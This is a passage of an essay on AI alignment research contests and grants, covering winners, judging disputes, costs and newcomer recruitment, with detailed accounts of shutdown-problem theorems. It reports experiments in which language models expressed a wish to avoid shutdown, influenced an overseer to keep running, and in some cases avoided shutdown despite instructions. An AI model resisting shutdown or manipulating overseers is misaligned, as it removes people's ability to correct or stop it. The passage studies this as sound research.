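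In July, Akash (2023) announced the results in *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*. The contests drew 118 submissions, seven of which won final prizes.

| Contest | Winner | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Goal misgeneralisation | Thane Ruthenis | $11,000 |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pedro Afonso Oitavén de Sousa | $6,000 |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Paul de Font-Reaulx | $5,000 |
| Shutdown | Elliott Thornley | $16,000 |
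| Shutdown | Maximilian Snyder | $11,000 |
| Shutdown | Ethan Perez, Sam Ringer, Kamile Lukosiute and Karina Nguyen | $6,000 |
| Shutdown | Elliot Nelson | $6,000 |

These prizes add up to $61,000. The results post counts five honourable mentions of $1,000 each but lists six, which brings the total to $66,000 or $67,000. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, lists a $75,000 grant for the project, a figure it last updated in January 2024.

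### The dispute over the judges

A machine learning researcher complained that the panel would look very strange to others in the field. By the researcher's count, the four judges named in advance had only one first-author paper between them at the top machine learning conferences, and it was by Lauro Langosco, a doctoral student who ended up judging the first stage. The researcher expected outsiders to conclude that the alignment community had hundreds of thousands of dollars but couldn't find one senior machine learning researcher to take its ideas seriously. Another researcher thought that large prizes, subjective criteria and judges from a small circle would look "pretty fishy", even if the judging was fair.

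The organisers replied that they had chosen people who had thought hard about these two problems. Langosco was first author of the first paper on goal misgeneralisation, and Soares was first author of a foundational paper on corrigibility. The organisers considered the panel reasonably but not extremely well credentialed. They added that several machine learning researchers had commented on the plans without finding them very strange, and that the contest was not mainly for established researchers. The first critic was unconvinced and guessed that more than 60% of their lab colleagues would react badly.

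A corrigibility researcher commenting on the contest associated panelists Soares and Wentworth with the view that alignment needs a scientific revolution, and worried about how they would treat more modest proposals. The researcher also thought that published proofs had already solved most of the technical side of corrigibility, and that the harder problem was getting companies to use the methods, which the contest did not cover.

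### Five of the winning entries

Several awards went to entries that the judges found interesting but incomplete. Ruthenis argued that a system in training tends to value things that lead to its intended goal instead of the goal itself, much as people evolved to love their children rather than to want to spread their genes. Each value a system learns may also depend on the values it already has, which makes the end result hard to predict. Wentworth said that neither he nor Ruthenis found the proposal particularly promising, but he thought it showed an unusually strong grasp of the problem.

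Sousa suggested explaining an AI through a series of ever simpler circuits, ending with one small enough to check exhaustively. Developers would train the AI and its explanation together. De Font-Reaulx pointed out that people can often predict each other's preferences about things nobody has considered, because they know that someone values one thing for the sake of another. An AI might learn to do the same. Wentworth liked the idea but saw little technical development of it.

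Perez and the other three used language models to write 154 sets of test questions for language models. They found that training on human feedback made models express a greater desire to avoid shutdown. Perez had advised the contest, so the other three shared the money.

Nelson proposed making shutdown valuable to the AI as a source of information. If an AI expects to score 60 with its present beliefs about its goal, but 90 if people shut it down, correct those beliefs and restart it, it has a reason to accept shutdown. It has no such reason if it is already certain of its goal, which is also when the off-switch example in the discussion of corrigibility went wrong.

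### Thornley's theorems

Thornley's entry contained two theorems about agents and shutdown buttons. Thornley later published an expanded version with three. The theorems concern an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent it from being pressed, or try to get it pressed.

Suppose the chance of a press is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. If the agent values staying on at 10 and shutting down at 4, its options are worth:

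- leave the button alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7
- prevent a press: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4
- cause a press: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6

The agent tries to prevent the button from being pressed. If it valued shutting down at 10 and staying on at 4, it would try to cause a press. Thornley proved this for a wider class of agents than those that maximise expected value. The main conditions are that the agent has consistent preferences, thinks at least one step ahead, prefers better chances of better outcomes and has no objection to tampering with the button in itself.

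An agent with no preference about shutdown would have no reason to tamper, but Thornley showed that a useful agent will rarely lack one. For example, an agent whose job is to discover facts might discover between zero and five in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when the running time is the same. If it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with three, it must therefore prefer a short run with four to that long run. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, the agent can lack a preference in at most six.

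The problem is worse if the agent is patient. Suppose it would discover one fewer fact today to discover three more tomorrow, so it prefers discovering five facts on each day to discovering six today and two tomorrow. If it also prefers six today and two tomorrow to discovering six today and then shutting down, it must prefer five on each day to shutting down after six. It will therefore give up a fact today to stay on tomorrow.

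Designers could try to train an agent to dislike tampering. Thornley doubted they could be confident of success, because "tampering" is a complicated concept and the dislike would have to be general and strong enough to hold in every likely situation.

### Preferences with gaps

The result about the 36 pairs assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If it is indifferent, a slight improvement to either option makes it prefer that one. People's preferences often don't work this way. Someone who can't choose between jobs in two cities may still be unable to choose after one employer adds $100 to the salary. Decision theorists call this a preferential gap.

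Thornley proposed training agents to have such a gap between any two runs that end in shutdown at different times. The fact-finding agent would still prefer five facts to four in runs of the same length, but it would have no preference between runs of different lengths, however many facts each contained.

An agent in the real world rarely knows when people will shut it down, so it also needs a way to choose between gambles. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) derives a rule from these preferences and some further conditions. The agent rates each option by adding up how well it would turn out for each possible shutdown time, ignoring how likely each time is.

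For example, suppose an agent is drafting a speech and people may shut it down early or late. It can put some effort into making a late shutdown more likely, but the speech will be worse as a result.

| Option | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score | Sum of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the odds alone | 60% | 4 | 9 | 6.0 | 13 |
| Change the odds | 30% | 3 | 8 | 6.5 | 11 |

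An agent that maximises its expected score changes the odds, but Thornley's agent doesn't, because changing them makes the speech worse no matter when shutdown comes.

Soares liked the way Thornley broke the problem into assumptions and asked which of them an agent could do without. He wanted a shorter entry and a fuller account of what happens when an agent gives up standard axioms of rational choice.

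### Snyder's circular preferences

Snyder's entry shows that some price is unavoidable. Writing as Audere (2023) in *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, Snyder considered two conditions that designers might want an agent to meet:

- **Sane bets:** if two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected score.
- **Weak indifference:** if one action scores higher than another when shutdown happens and also when it doesn't, the agent prefers it, whatever the actions do to the chance of shutdown.

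Snyder proved that an agent meeting both can end up with circular preferences. The proof uses four actions, and these invented numbers show the pattern:

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Score if shut down | Score if not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| C | 10% | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

1. A and B carry the same chance of shutdown and A has the higher expected score, so the agent prefers A to B.
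2. B scores higher than C in both cases (2 against 1, and 12 against 11), so it prefers B to C.
3. C and D carry the same chance of shutdown and C has the higher expected score, so it prefers C to D.
4. D scores higher than A in both cases, so it prefers D to A.

The agent therefore prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, so whichever action it picks, it would rather have picked another. Snyder showed that a similar case exists for every nontrivial utility function, so a designer has to give up at least one of the conditions.

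Thornley's rule makes an agent turn down sensible bets. The two scores add up to 10 for A and 14 for B, so an agent that adds them chooses B, even though B's expected score is only a third of A's. Shutdown is 90% likely either way, but the agent gives the unlikely case as much weight as the likely one.

One reader thought the "sane bets" condition was the right one to drop. Suppose an AI could stop people worrying about its plans by changing their values, and would almost certainly avoid shutdown whether or not it did. The condition would require it to manipulate them whenever this raised its score. Soares expected the proof to help in examining other proposals, since a critic can ask which condition each one fails to meet.

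### Tests of Thornley's proposal

*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley et al.) first tested the proposal on simple agents that collect coins on a grid. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to neural networks in unfamiliar grids and to language models.

In one of their grids, the agent can collect a coin worth 2 before it shuts down. If it presses a button that delays shutdown, it can reach a coin worth 4. The agent plays each grid 32 times and can't remember its earlier choices. For a coin worth c, its reward is

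λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where i is the number of the current attempt, a is how many times the agent has already chosen this running time, k is the number of running times available, m is the most it could collect in this one, and λ is a constant below 1.

Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the short run twice. On the third attempt, the best coin earns 0.9 in another short run and about 1.11 in a long one. The agent would do best to alternate, but it can't remember which run is due, so it learns to choose between short and long runs at random and then collect the best coin available.

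In new grids, agents trained this way collected 74% of what they could have collected in the running time they chose. Agents with an ordinary reward collected 67% or 64%, depending on the training algorithm. Cullen and colleagues suspected that choosing at random had prevented overfitting. A small language model learned the pattern almost perfectly, picking the best short option in 564 of 1,000 test questions and the best long one in the other 436.

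They also gave language models 100 questions in which the model could keep itself running by influencing a human overseer. Models chose to do this 91% of the time after ordinary training and 47% of the time after training with Thornley's method. But a model that had only learned to pick at random between two options would also choose it about 50% of the time.

A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports a better test, on two larger models with 8 billion parameters each. The test used 500 multiple-choice questions like the one about the speech, none of which had appeared in training. The average probability of paying to change the shutdown time fell from 62% to 30% in one model and from 42% to 23% in the other. Random choice would give 50%, so it can't explain these results. Still, an agent that fully followed Thornley's rule would never pay. Answering multiple-choice questions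 is also much easier than leaving a real off-switch alone during a long task.

#### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions both the theorems and the remedy. Thornley's agent decides what to do about the button before anyone has asked it to stop. Thorstad compares it to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is evidence that something is wrong, and an agent that cares about people's wishes may prefer to comply. Thornley had argued that full alignment is difficult, but Thorstad thinks this falls far short of showing that an agent would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

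This weakens the theorems as evidence of catastrophic risk, but it matters less for their other purpose, which was to identify what designers would have to change. An agent that objects to disobeying a shutdown request does not meet all of Thornley's conditions, though it is not yet known whether training can reliably produce such an agent.

Thorstad describes experiments on models from 2025. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them that asking for the next one would shut them down. Three models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When told to allow shutdown, two of them avoided it in 2% of runs or fewer, but Grok 4 still did so in 72%. A DeepMind team then eliminated the behaviour in the three models it studied by explaining more clearly how they should shut down.

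Thorstad also objects that Thornley's method makes agents less useful. In the grid with two coins, an ordinary agent always takes the longer run and collects 4, while an agent that chooses each run half the time collects 3 on average. If the second coin were worth 100, the ordinary agent would collect 100 and the other would average 51. Cullen and colleagues give both agents a perfect score for usefulness, because they measure it separately for each running time. They acknowledge that this isn't the everyday meaning of the word, but an agent that always chose to run longer would have the preference they want to remove. They expect the loss to be small when an agent can't control how long it runs, and planned to test this.

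### What a much larger prize might cost

While the AI Alignment Awards were in development, Rethink Priorities roughly costed a prize of up to $1 billion. It started from an estimate that people had spent 1 million hours on P versus NP, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, and multiplied by seven to get 7 million hours over about 20 years for all seven.

The author guessed that a reasonably successful alignment prize would attract one fortieth of that, and gave a 5% chance that the prize would be very successful and attract a quarter.

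| Outcome | Hours of research | Cost per hour, $1 billion prize | Cost per hour, $100 million prize with as much work | Cost per hour, $100 million prize with 80% as much work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonably successful | 175,000 | $5,700 | $570 | $710 |
| Very successful | 1.75 million | $570 | $57 | $71 |

The same author estimated that people had spent about 3.1 million hours on AI safety up to then, so the reasonably successful prize would add about 6% to that total and the very successful one more than 50%.

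The figures assume the organisers pay out the whole prize. They might not have to if nobody solved the problem, but the author feared that withholding the money would damage the field's reputation. The other assumptions are weak too. The six remaining Millennium problems may not have attracted as much work as P versus NP, and the author came to think existing alignment contests would be a better basis for the estimate.

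The AI Alignment Awards suggest that small contests can be much cheaper. They paid about $560 in prizes per submission. Nobody recorded how long entrants worked, but if they averaged ten hours each, the cost was about $56 an hour, roughly the lowest figure in the table. But an hour spent on a 500-word essay may be worth less than an hour of sustained research.

A billion-dollar prize would also need a question with a clear test of success. The author doubted that alignment researchers could agree on one, and considered several prizes of around $10 million as an alternative.

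### Contests and grants since 2023

Open Philanthropy ran a larger essay contest while the AI Alignment Awards were still open. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reports 135 submissions and prizes of $25,000 to $75,000, all worth more than Thornley's. The essays were about when transformative AI might arrive and how dangerous it could be, which overlapped only partly with alignment proposals.

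In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, offered much smaller sums for examples of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova et al., 2025) describes the contest, which ran from August 5 to September 9 and paid one award of $1,000, three of $500 and five of $250, for a total of $3,750. It drew 295 submissions, two and a half times as many as the AI Alignment Awards had attracted with almost 18 times the money. The task was more concrete, since entrants had to demonstrate a problem instead of proposing a solution. Palisade also published the submissions, which the organisers of the original AI Alignment Prize had refused to do.

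Unlike a prize, the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project pays for research before it is done. It began in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed each application's relevance, feasibility and originality, the usability of its results, and the team's ability. They shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60.

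Fewer than 8% of applicants received a grant, not much more than the 6% of entries that won a final prize in the AI Alignment Awards. But unsuccessful applicants had only written a proposal, while people who lose a contest may already have done the research. The grants can also pay for computing power and for months of work by a team. The recipients include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and a Stanford group trying to make the results of training more predictable. However, grant reviewers have to judge work that doesn't exist yet, whereas the judges of Snyder's entry could check a finished proof.

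By the time the institute announced these grants, new partners had raised the project's total funding to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The institute also planned another round.

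## Whether the prizes brought in new people

In round two, Mowshowitz and Slepnev thanked everyone who had not won and told them that "your participation is the whole point". According to LessWrong's summary, the prize was meant to encourage better work. A contest can do that without bringing in new people, since experienced researchers may write better papers.

### Who won the AI Alignment Prize

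Eight of the 17 awards, worth $38,000 in total, went at least partly to Garrabrant, Kosoy or Turner. The other nine, worth $22,000 in total, went to ten people.

In the first two rounds, the organisers listed each winner's affiliation. Eight awards totalling $25,000 went to people at MIRI, FRI, FHI, DeepMind or the Australian National University. Three awards totalling $5,000 went to Maxwell, Mennen and Zhu, whom the organisers listed as unaffiliated. The average award was $3,125 for the first group and about $1,670 for the second.

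Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) stopped listing winners' affiliations in round three and didn't list them in round four either. They paid $30,000 across those two rounds. Kosoy, Demski and Garrabrant, all of MIRI, won a combined $15,000. Turner, a student, won $10,000, and Carey and Dai won $2,500 each.

| Winner | Prize money | Situation at first award | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanessa Kosoy | $11,500 | MIRI | Infra-Bayesianism; ran ALTER's prize |
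| Alexander Turner | $10,000 | Doctoral student working on molecule design | 2022 thesis on power-seeking; joined Google DeepMind |
| Scott Garrabrant | $9,000, plus a share of $7,500 | MIRI | Cartesian frames |
| Abram Demski | Share of $7,500 | MIRI | Won an ELK prize |
| Tom Everitt | Share of $5,000 | Australian National University and DeepMind | Reward tampering; corrigibility, with Carey |
| Marcus Hutter | Share of $5,000 | Australian National University | Agents that model each other; limits of imitation |
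| Stuart Armstrong | $3,000 | FHI | Research agenda on preferences; concept extrapolation |
| Ryan Carey | $2,500 | Earlier recipient of a grant from Christiano | Corrigibility, with Everitt |
| Wei Dai | $2,500 | Longtime contributor to LessWrong | More posts on human-AI safety |
| Tobias Baumann | $2,000 | FRI | Quantitative model of surrogate goals |
| Caspar Oesterheld | $2,000 | FRI | Safe Pareto improvements; tests of surrogate goals |
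| John Maxwell | $2,000 | Unaffiliated | Won an early ELK award |
| Alex Mennen | $2,000 | Unaffiliated | Not recorded in the prize threads |
| Alex Zhu | $1,000 | Unaffiliated | Not recorded in the prize threads |

Most of the winners' later work continues what they were already doing. Christiano, for example, had awarded Carey $10,000 for alignment research before the prize existed, and Carey was still working on alignment in July 2023. In a comment under the results that Akash posted for the AI Alignment Awards, Carey said he would present his paper on corrigibility at a conference the next month.

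Some people with no affiliation were not newcomers either. Mennen had attended a training programme for alignment researchers. Dai had been discussing these problems for years and had already won the top award in Christiano's contest for criticism.

#### Turner's case

After the last round, a LessWrong team member reviewed the list of awards, counting 16 instead of 17. As far as they could tell, every winner either worked on alignment full-time or had enough financial support to give the prize their full attention.

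Turner replied in Mowshowitz and Slepnev's thread that this was not true of him. During round three he was researching computational molecule design and finishing his coursework. He had no research funding during the school year and spent some of his time as a teaching assistant. He worked on whitelisting for five to ten hours a week over a few months, and also thought about it on walks, in the shower and in class when he was bored. He had the main idea within an hour of first thinking about *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

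His second post took less time. He spent about five hours of a flight from Amsterdam to Portland working out how to stop an agent from being clingy, then three hours formalising the answer and five making it presentable.

At least one winner, Turner, was working on alignment in his spare time when he won and later made a career of it. But the prize probably did not get him started. He had developed whitelisting for an application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, and then extended it for the final project of a statistics course, so he had reasons to do the work without a prize. The prize may have given him a reason to write it up in public, where Demski's criticism led to the second post. Turner never said how much the money or the recognition influenced his choice of career.

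### What people said the prize changed

A reader asked the round-one winners whether they would have written their entries anyway. Garrabrant had written about 20% of *Goodhart Taxonomy* and left it in a drafts folder for months, so the prize seems to have led him to write the rest. Kosoy gave a similar account of her research agenda after round four. She was usually reluctant to publish anything without a substantial theorem, partly for good reasons and partly, she admitted, as a matter of motivation, but an essay seemed suitable for this prize. Looking back, she thought writing it had been the right decision whether or not it won.

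These are the two clearest cases of work that would not have happened without the prize, but both authors already worked with MIRI. The prize changed what they published without adding anyone to the field.

The best evidence of an effect on an outsider is a reader's comment under the round-one results. The reader said the prize had spurred them to put real effort into alignment, "for reasons I don't fully understand". They ruled out the money, and did not think the offer of feedback was a strong incentive, because anything worthwhile on LessWrong would get comments anyway. Their best guess was that amateurs took the prize as a sign that serious researchers wanted to hear from them.

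The first announcement made no impression on this reader, who thought of taking part only after seeing the list of winners. The winners included someone the reader had once argued with on LessWrong and regarded as an equal. A list of only well-known professionals might not have had this effect, which is some reason to value the small awards to unaffiliated people. Those awards otherwise look like a minor part of the prize.

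In the comments under the round-one results posted by Mowshowitz and colleagues, the organisers also asked several readers individually to enter the next round. One was already reading philosophical work on reference, meaning how words and thoughts come to be about things, and promised to rush a little to meet the deadline, adding "prize working as intended". The prize sped up this work, but the reading turned out not to be useful, and the person reported having too little for a post by the deadline.

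Others said the prize had not affected them, or had ended before it could. One person considered writing more to compete but did no extra work. A doctoral student who had entered Christiano's contest for criticism was sorry to see the prize end, because they had hoped it would later give them some extra motivation to finish and post papers. Another commenter thought AI safety camps, where people work on alignment together for a short period, had been significantly more effective than the prize, but gave no figures.

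Very few of these people mentioned money as a motive. Everitt, who described winning as inspiring, agreed with Maxwell's remark that recognition mattered more. This fits the doubts about cash that Slepnev expressed when he closed the prize.

All of this is weak evidence. Around a dozen people volunteered accounts of how the prize had affected their work, compared with roughly 100 entries. Winners are more likely than losers to read a results thread and to say something kind in it. People who entered once and gave up are the least likely to have read the last announcement a year later. Nobody can be sure what they would have done without the prize, and Garrabrant's draft, for example, might have been finished in another six months anyway.

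### Paying for work already under way

The dispute over the award to Everitt and Hutter was about whether the judges should consider the prize's counterfactual impact. The reader who objected thought a prize should pay for new work. Christiano wanted good work to be paid for reliably, and he feared that a test of counterfactual impact would encourage winners to exaggerate.

The reader's complaint is correct about the paper, since an award in April can't have caused work that was already well advanced in January. This is true to some extent of every award, because judges pay after the work is finished and only the expectation of a prize can influence it. An award matters mainly because it shapes what the next group of entrants expects.

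Suppose a professional has nearly finished a paper that the judges will value at $10,000, and an amateur could write an essay worth $6,000 but will do so only with a reasonable chance of winning. If the judges pay for quality, the professional enters with little extra work and wins. If the amateur foresees this, they don't write the essay, and the field loses $6,000 worth of work. If the judges instead pay only for work that the prize caused, the amateur writes the essay, but the professional now has a reason to describe the paper as a response to the prize, or to delay starting the next one until a round opens.

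Both problems appeared in the threads. Some people lost interest in the prize because they expected professionals to win it. Christiano said he could already feel some pressure on people to present their work as counterfactual, and wished there were less of it. After reading his reply, one commenter agreed that this pressure hurts people's motivation more than it helps.

#### The arguments for paying for quality

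Christiano's point about honesty is hard to answer. Garrabrant and Kosoy gave their accounts when the rules attached no consequences to what they said. If the organisers had required such statements, every winner would have made one, and nobody could have learned anything from them.

His other point, about paying researchers reliably, is a weaker defence of this prize. At the rate of his earlier grants, the whole $60,000 would have supported one person for six months. Winning $2,000 was a pleasant surprise for a professional, but it didn't make their income more secure. The organisers also closed the prize nine months after making the disputed award.

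One reader defended the award by comparing it to weather forecasting and similar work. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. The reader thought forecasters should be trained by rewarding overall accuracy and treating poor calibration as a clue about how to improve. Rewarding calibration alone would fail because, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated without telling people which days are more likely to be wet. A prize that paid only for counterfactual work would have a similar weakness, because much of the work that nobody would do without a prize is not worth doing.

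Another reader thought the argument missed the purpose of the prize. If the prize was meant to make alignment research more prestigious, it did not matter whether it had motivated the winners, as long as people trusted the judges to pick the most useful work. That reasoning would justify the award to Everitt and Hutter, whose paper the judges praised for its rigour. But prestige takes time to build, and by the end the organisers thought they had little of it to offer.

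One commenter suggested a compromise, which was to look for work that was useful and would not have been done without the prize. The commenter thought someone should spend an hour or two looking for a way to do this without strange side effects, and that the judges should reward usefulness alone if nobody found one. The reader who had complained accepted that most cases were unclear but thought this one was obvious, and may have been right. A rule excluding only papers already in circulation before a round opened would have been fairly easy to check, although it would have missed finished drafts that had not been shared.

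#### Whether incentives need more time

The commenter who thought the prize had ended too soon argued that one could expect important new work within about six months only if alignment were fairly easy to make progress on and many people were able to do it. The commenter doubted both, and thought it could take more than a year of prizes before promising newcomers had learned enough to compete.

If this is right, people without research jobs should have won a growing share of the money. Their share was 27% in round one (Maxwell and Mennen), 7% in round two (Zhu), 25% in round three (Turner) and 38% in round four (Turner again), or 50% with Dai included. The rise after round two fits the prediction, but it is almost entirely due to one student, Turner. The number of participants was also falling, though it should eventually grow if the argument is right.

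The argument is also difficult to test, because supporters of any prize that fails to attract newcomers in its first year can say that it needed another. The argument would be more useful with a prediction, such as how many first-time entrants a prize should have after two years. The AI Alignment Prize was not a fair trial of the idea, because it lasted 14 months and its organizers never promised to run it for longer.

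### Newcomers in the ELK contest

The Alignment Research Center also wanted its ELK contest to help new people start contributing. It did not publish the prize-winners' backgrounds, so nobody can calculate what share of the money went to newcomers.

The known cases are mixed. Demski and Maxwell had both won the earlier prize. Jacob Hilton was a researcher at OpenAI and later joined the center. Sam Marks, who won $20,000, was a mathematics doctoral student at Harvard and later became an alignment researcher at Anthropic. Marks is the closest equivalent to Turner, though in both cases someone able to win might have joined the field anyway.

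A newcomer's chances were better in the ELK contest than in the AI Alignment Prize. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* names seven winners among the first 25 people, or 28%, while six of more than 40 entries won in round one of the AI Alignment Prize. These seven ELK winners averaged $10,000 each.

The center's first four awards went to David Dalrymple ($5,000), Ramana Kumar ($3,000), Maxwell ($2,000) and Yonadav Shavit ($1,000) for ideas they had already proposed, so the money could not have prompted those ideas. But one recipient, who had been on LessWrong for only about a month, said the award made them "want to try harder at ELK". So an unexpected payment for finished work can encourage someone new, at least when the contest is still open and there is more to do.

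Small details of the rules affected people with other commitments. The center at first said it might end the contest early if it received many entries. One reader was reluctant to begin because they could work on the problem only in short periods over several weeks, and the contest might close before they finished. The rules later gave February 15 as the closing date.

The comment thread shows that the contest reached people outside the field. People posted more than 100 comments, many of them questions or proposed solutions, and many of those who asked questions had probably never thought about alignment in detail. Some commenters took the example literally and proposed better ways to guard a diamond, including an acrylic glass box with sensors on the inside. The center had invited questions "no matter how 'dumb'", and its researchers spent time answering them.

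#### The contest as a test of fit

Karnofsky made his own attempt with almost no formal technical education, though he had spent a great deal of time discussing AI risk with Christiano. He estimated that he spent 10 to 15 hours reading the report, looking for counterexamples and getting feedback on a first set of ideas, and then another 10 to 15 hours on the proposals that would have won him $15,000. He did some of this on walks, and much of it felt like leisure. He did not think his proposals were real progress on alignment, but he had wanted to understand why the problem was hard and felt he had managed that.

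At $500 to $750 an hour, the prize would have been generous pay for a beginner, but few beginners could talk to Christiano. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the ELK report, was more cautious about her own chances. She estimated that, given the report, she would have needed about 10 hours to read it and get an idea, and 10 more to develop the idea, for a 50% chance of winning $5,000. That averages 40 hours per prize, or $125 an hour, not counting the chance of a larger award.

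A researcher at the center suggested that someone with a degree in mathematics or computer science and no experience of alignment might be a good fit for the field if they could produce a decent proposal after about 30 hours, with 10 hours for reading, 10 for clearing up confusions and 10 for writing the proposal. For someone who had already thought about alignment a lot, the standard was two to eight hours, and the researcher expected many professionals to need less than one hour. People who did not meet these standards might still be good at research.

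These figures show an advantage for insiders that is not visible in the list of winners. A professional who needed an hour to win the minimum prize would earn $5,000 an hour, while a successful newcomer who needed 30 hours would earn about $167 an hour. One experienced researcher spent roughly five hours with the report and then wrote a proposal in about an hour. But the newcomer would also learn whether to spend years on the subject, which the professional already knew, so even a losing entry could be worthwhile.

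Lack of confidence was another obstacle. A machine learning engineer with about seven years' experience came up with two possible strategies in two hours, but hesitated to submit them for fear of wasting the center's time. Two people replied with encouragement, and a member of the center's staff confirmed that the center wanted to see the strategies.

### Newcomers in the AI Alignment Awards

*Announcing AI Alignment Awards* was the most explicit of the prize announcements about seeking new people. Its stated hopes were to find promising researchers, make the two problems better known and make some progress on them.

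An early version of the rules suited the aim of bringing in new people. It gave 25% of the marks for understanding the problem, 50% for explaining how the proposal would help and 25% for explaining its limitations, so a thoughtful beginner could earn half the marks without a new idea. The rules also required judges in both stages to grade essays without knowing who wrote them.

None of the named winners had won the AI Alignment Prize. Thornley, who received the largest award, was an Oxford philosopher. His work on the shutdown problem grew into a research programme with several co-authors and experiments on language models. De Font-Reaulx wrote in his entry that his ideas needed to be better integrated with existing work on alignment, which suggests that he came from outside the field. Jan Betley received an honourable mention and $1,000, and was later the first author of *Emergent Misalignment*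 (2025), a widely discussed paper on how training a language model to do one bad thing can make it behave badly in general.

One award did not fit the aim. It went to Perez, Ringer, Lukosiute and Nguyen, who worked at Anthropic, for a large research paper of the kind that had caused the argument in 2018. Employees of a leading AI company therefore received about 10% of the money for final prizes, a much smaller share than professionals had received from the AI Alignment Prize.

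In the comments under Akash's results, an entrant who did not mention winning anything called the contest worthwhile because it "forced me to read more" about how complex alignment is. Someone else learned of the contest only from the results and asked when the next one would be. The organisers did not report how many of the 118 submissions came from first-time researchers, or what the entrants did afterwards, although they had everyone's contact details and could have asked. The outcome of ALTER's contest, which was open at the same time, is easier to measure because its winner might be offered a research job.

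### Research on other contests

Economists have much better data on contests in science and software, where thousands of people compete on problems with clear answers. In *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (2010), Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani studied 166 scientific problems that companies' research laboratories had opened to outsiders, with more than 12,000 scientists taking part. The further a scientist's field was from the problem's, the more likely they were to provide a winning solution. Women, whom Jeppesen and Lakhani considered less central to the scientific establishment, also did significantly better than men.

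This is encouraging for anyone who wants a prize to attract outsiders, and Thornley's success fits it. But those companies could usually tell whether a solution worked, and their reviewers did not know who had sent it. Most entrants to the AI Alignment Prize posted their work under their own names or familiar pseudonyms, and the judges decided what counted as progress. Those conditions are harder for an outsider with an unfamiliar approach. Maxwell's award is an example, since the judges liked some of his ideas but not his design.

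*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Kevin Boudreau, Nicola Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) analysed 9,661 software contests. Extra competitors reduced everyone's incentive to work hard, because each had a smaller chance of winning, but made it more likely that somebody would find an exceptional solution. The loss of effort mattered more for routine problems, and the chance of an exceptional solution mattered more when nobody knew in advance which approach would work.

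For example, suppose each of ten entrants has a 5% chance of finding an excellent idea. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is about 40%. With 40 entrants, that chance rises to about 70%, even if each tries less hard and has only a 3% chance. Alignment is a very uncertain problem, so this suggests the organisers were right to want many entries and to worry when the number fell.

In *Performance Responses to Competition Across Skill Levels in Rank-Order Tournaments*, Boudreau, Lakhani and Michael Menietti (2016) studied who loses motivation, using data on 2,775 contestants in 755 programming contests. The contests assigned people to groups at random, so differences in performance were unlikely to come from people choosing their competitors. Most contestants did worse when they faced more competitors, but the most skilled did better.

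A similar pattern could explain part of the AI Alignment Prize's history. Garrabrant won a crowded first round and came back with four posts, while a participant in round two felt discouraged by how polished the winning entries were. However, the experiment measured how well programmers performed in a contest they had already joined, not whether they entered another. The AI Alignment Prize also kept losing people when there were fewer rivals, which an aversion to crowds can't explain. Separate awards for first-time entrants would have spared beginners from competing against the strongest entrants, but none of the three contests tried them.
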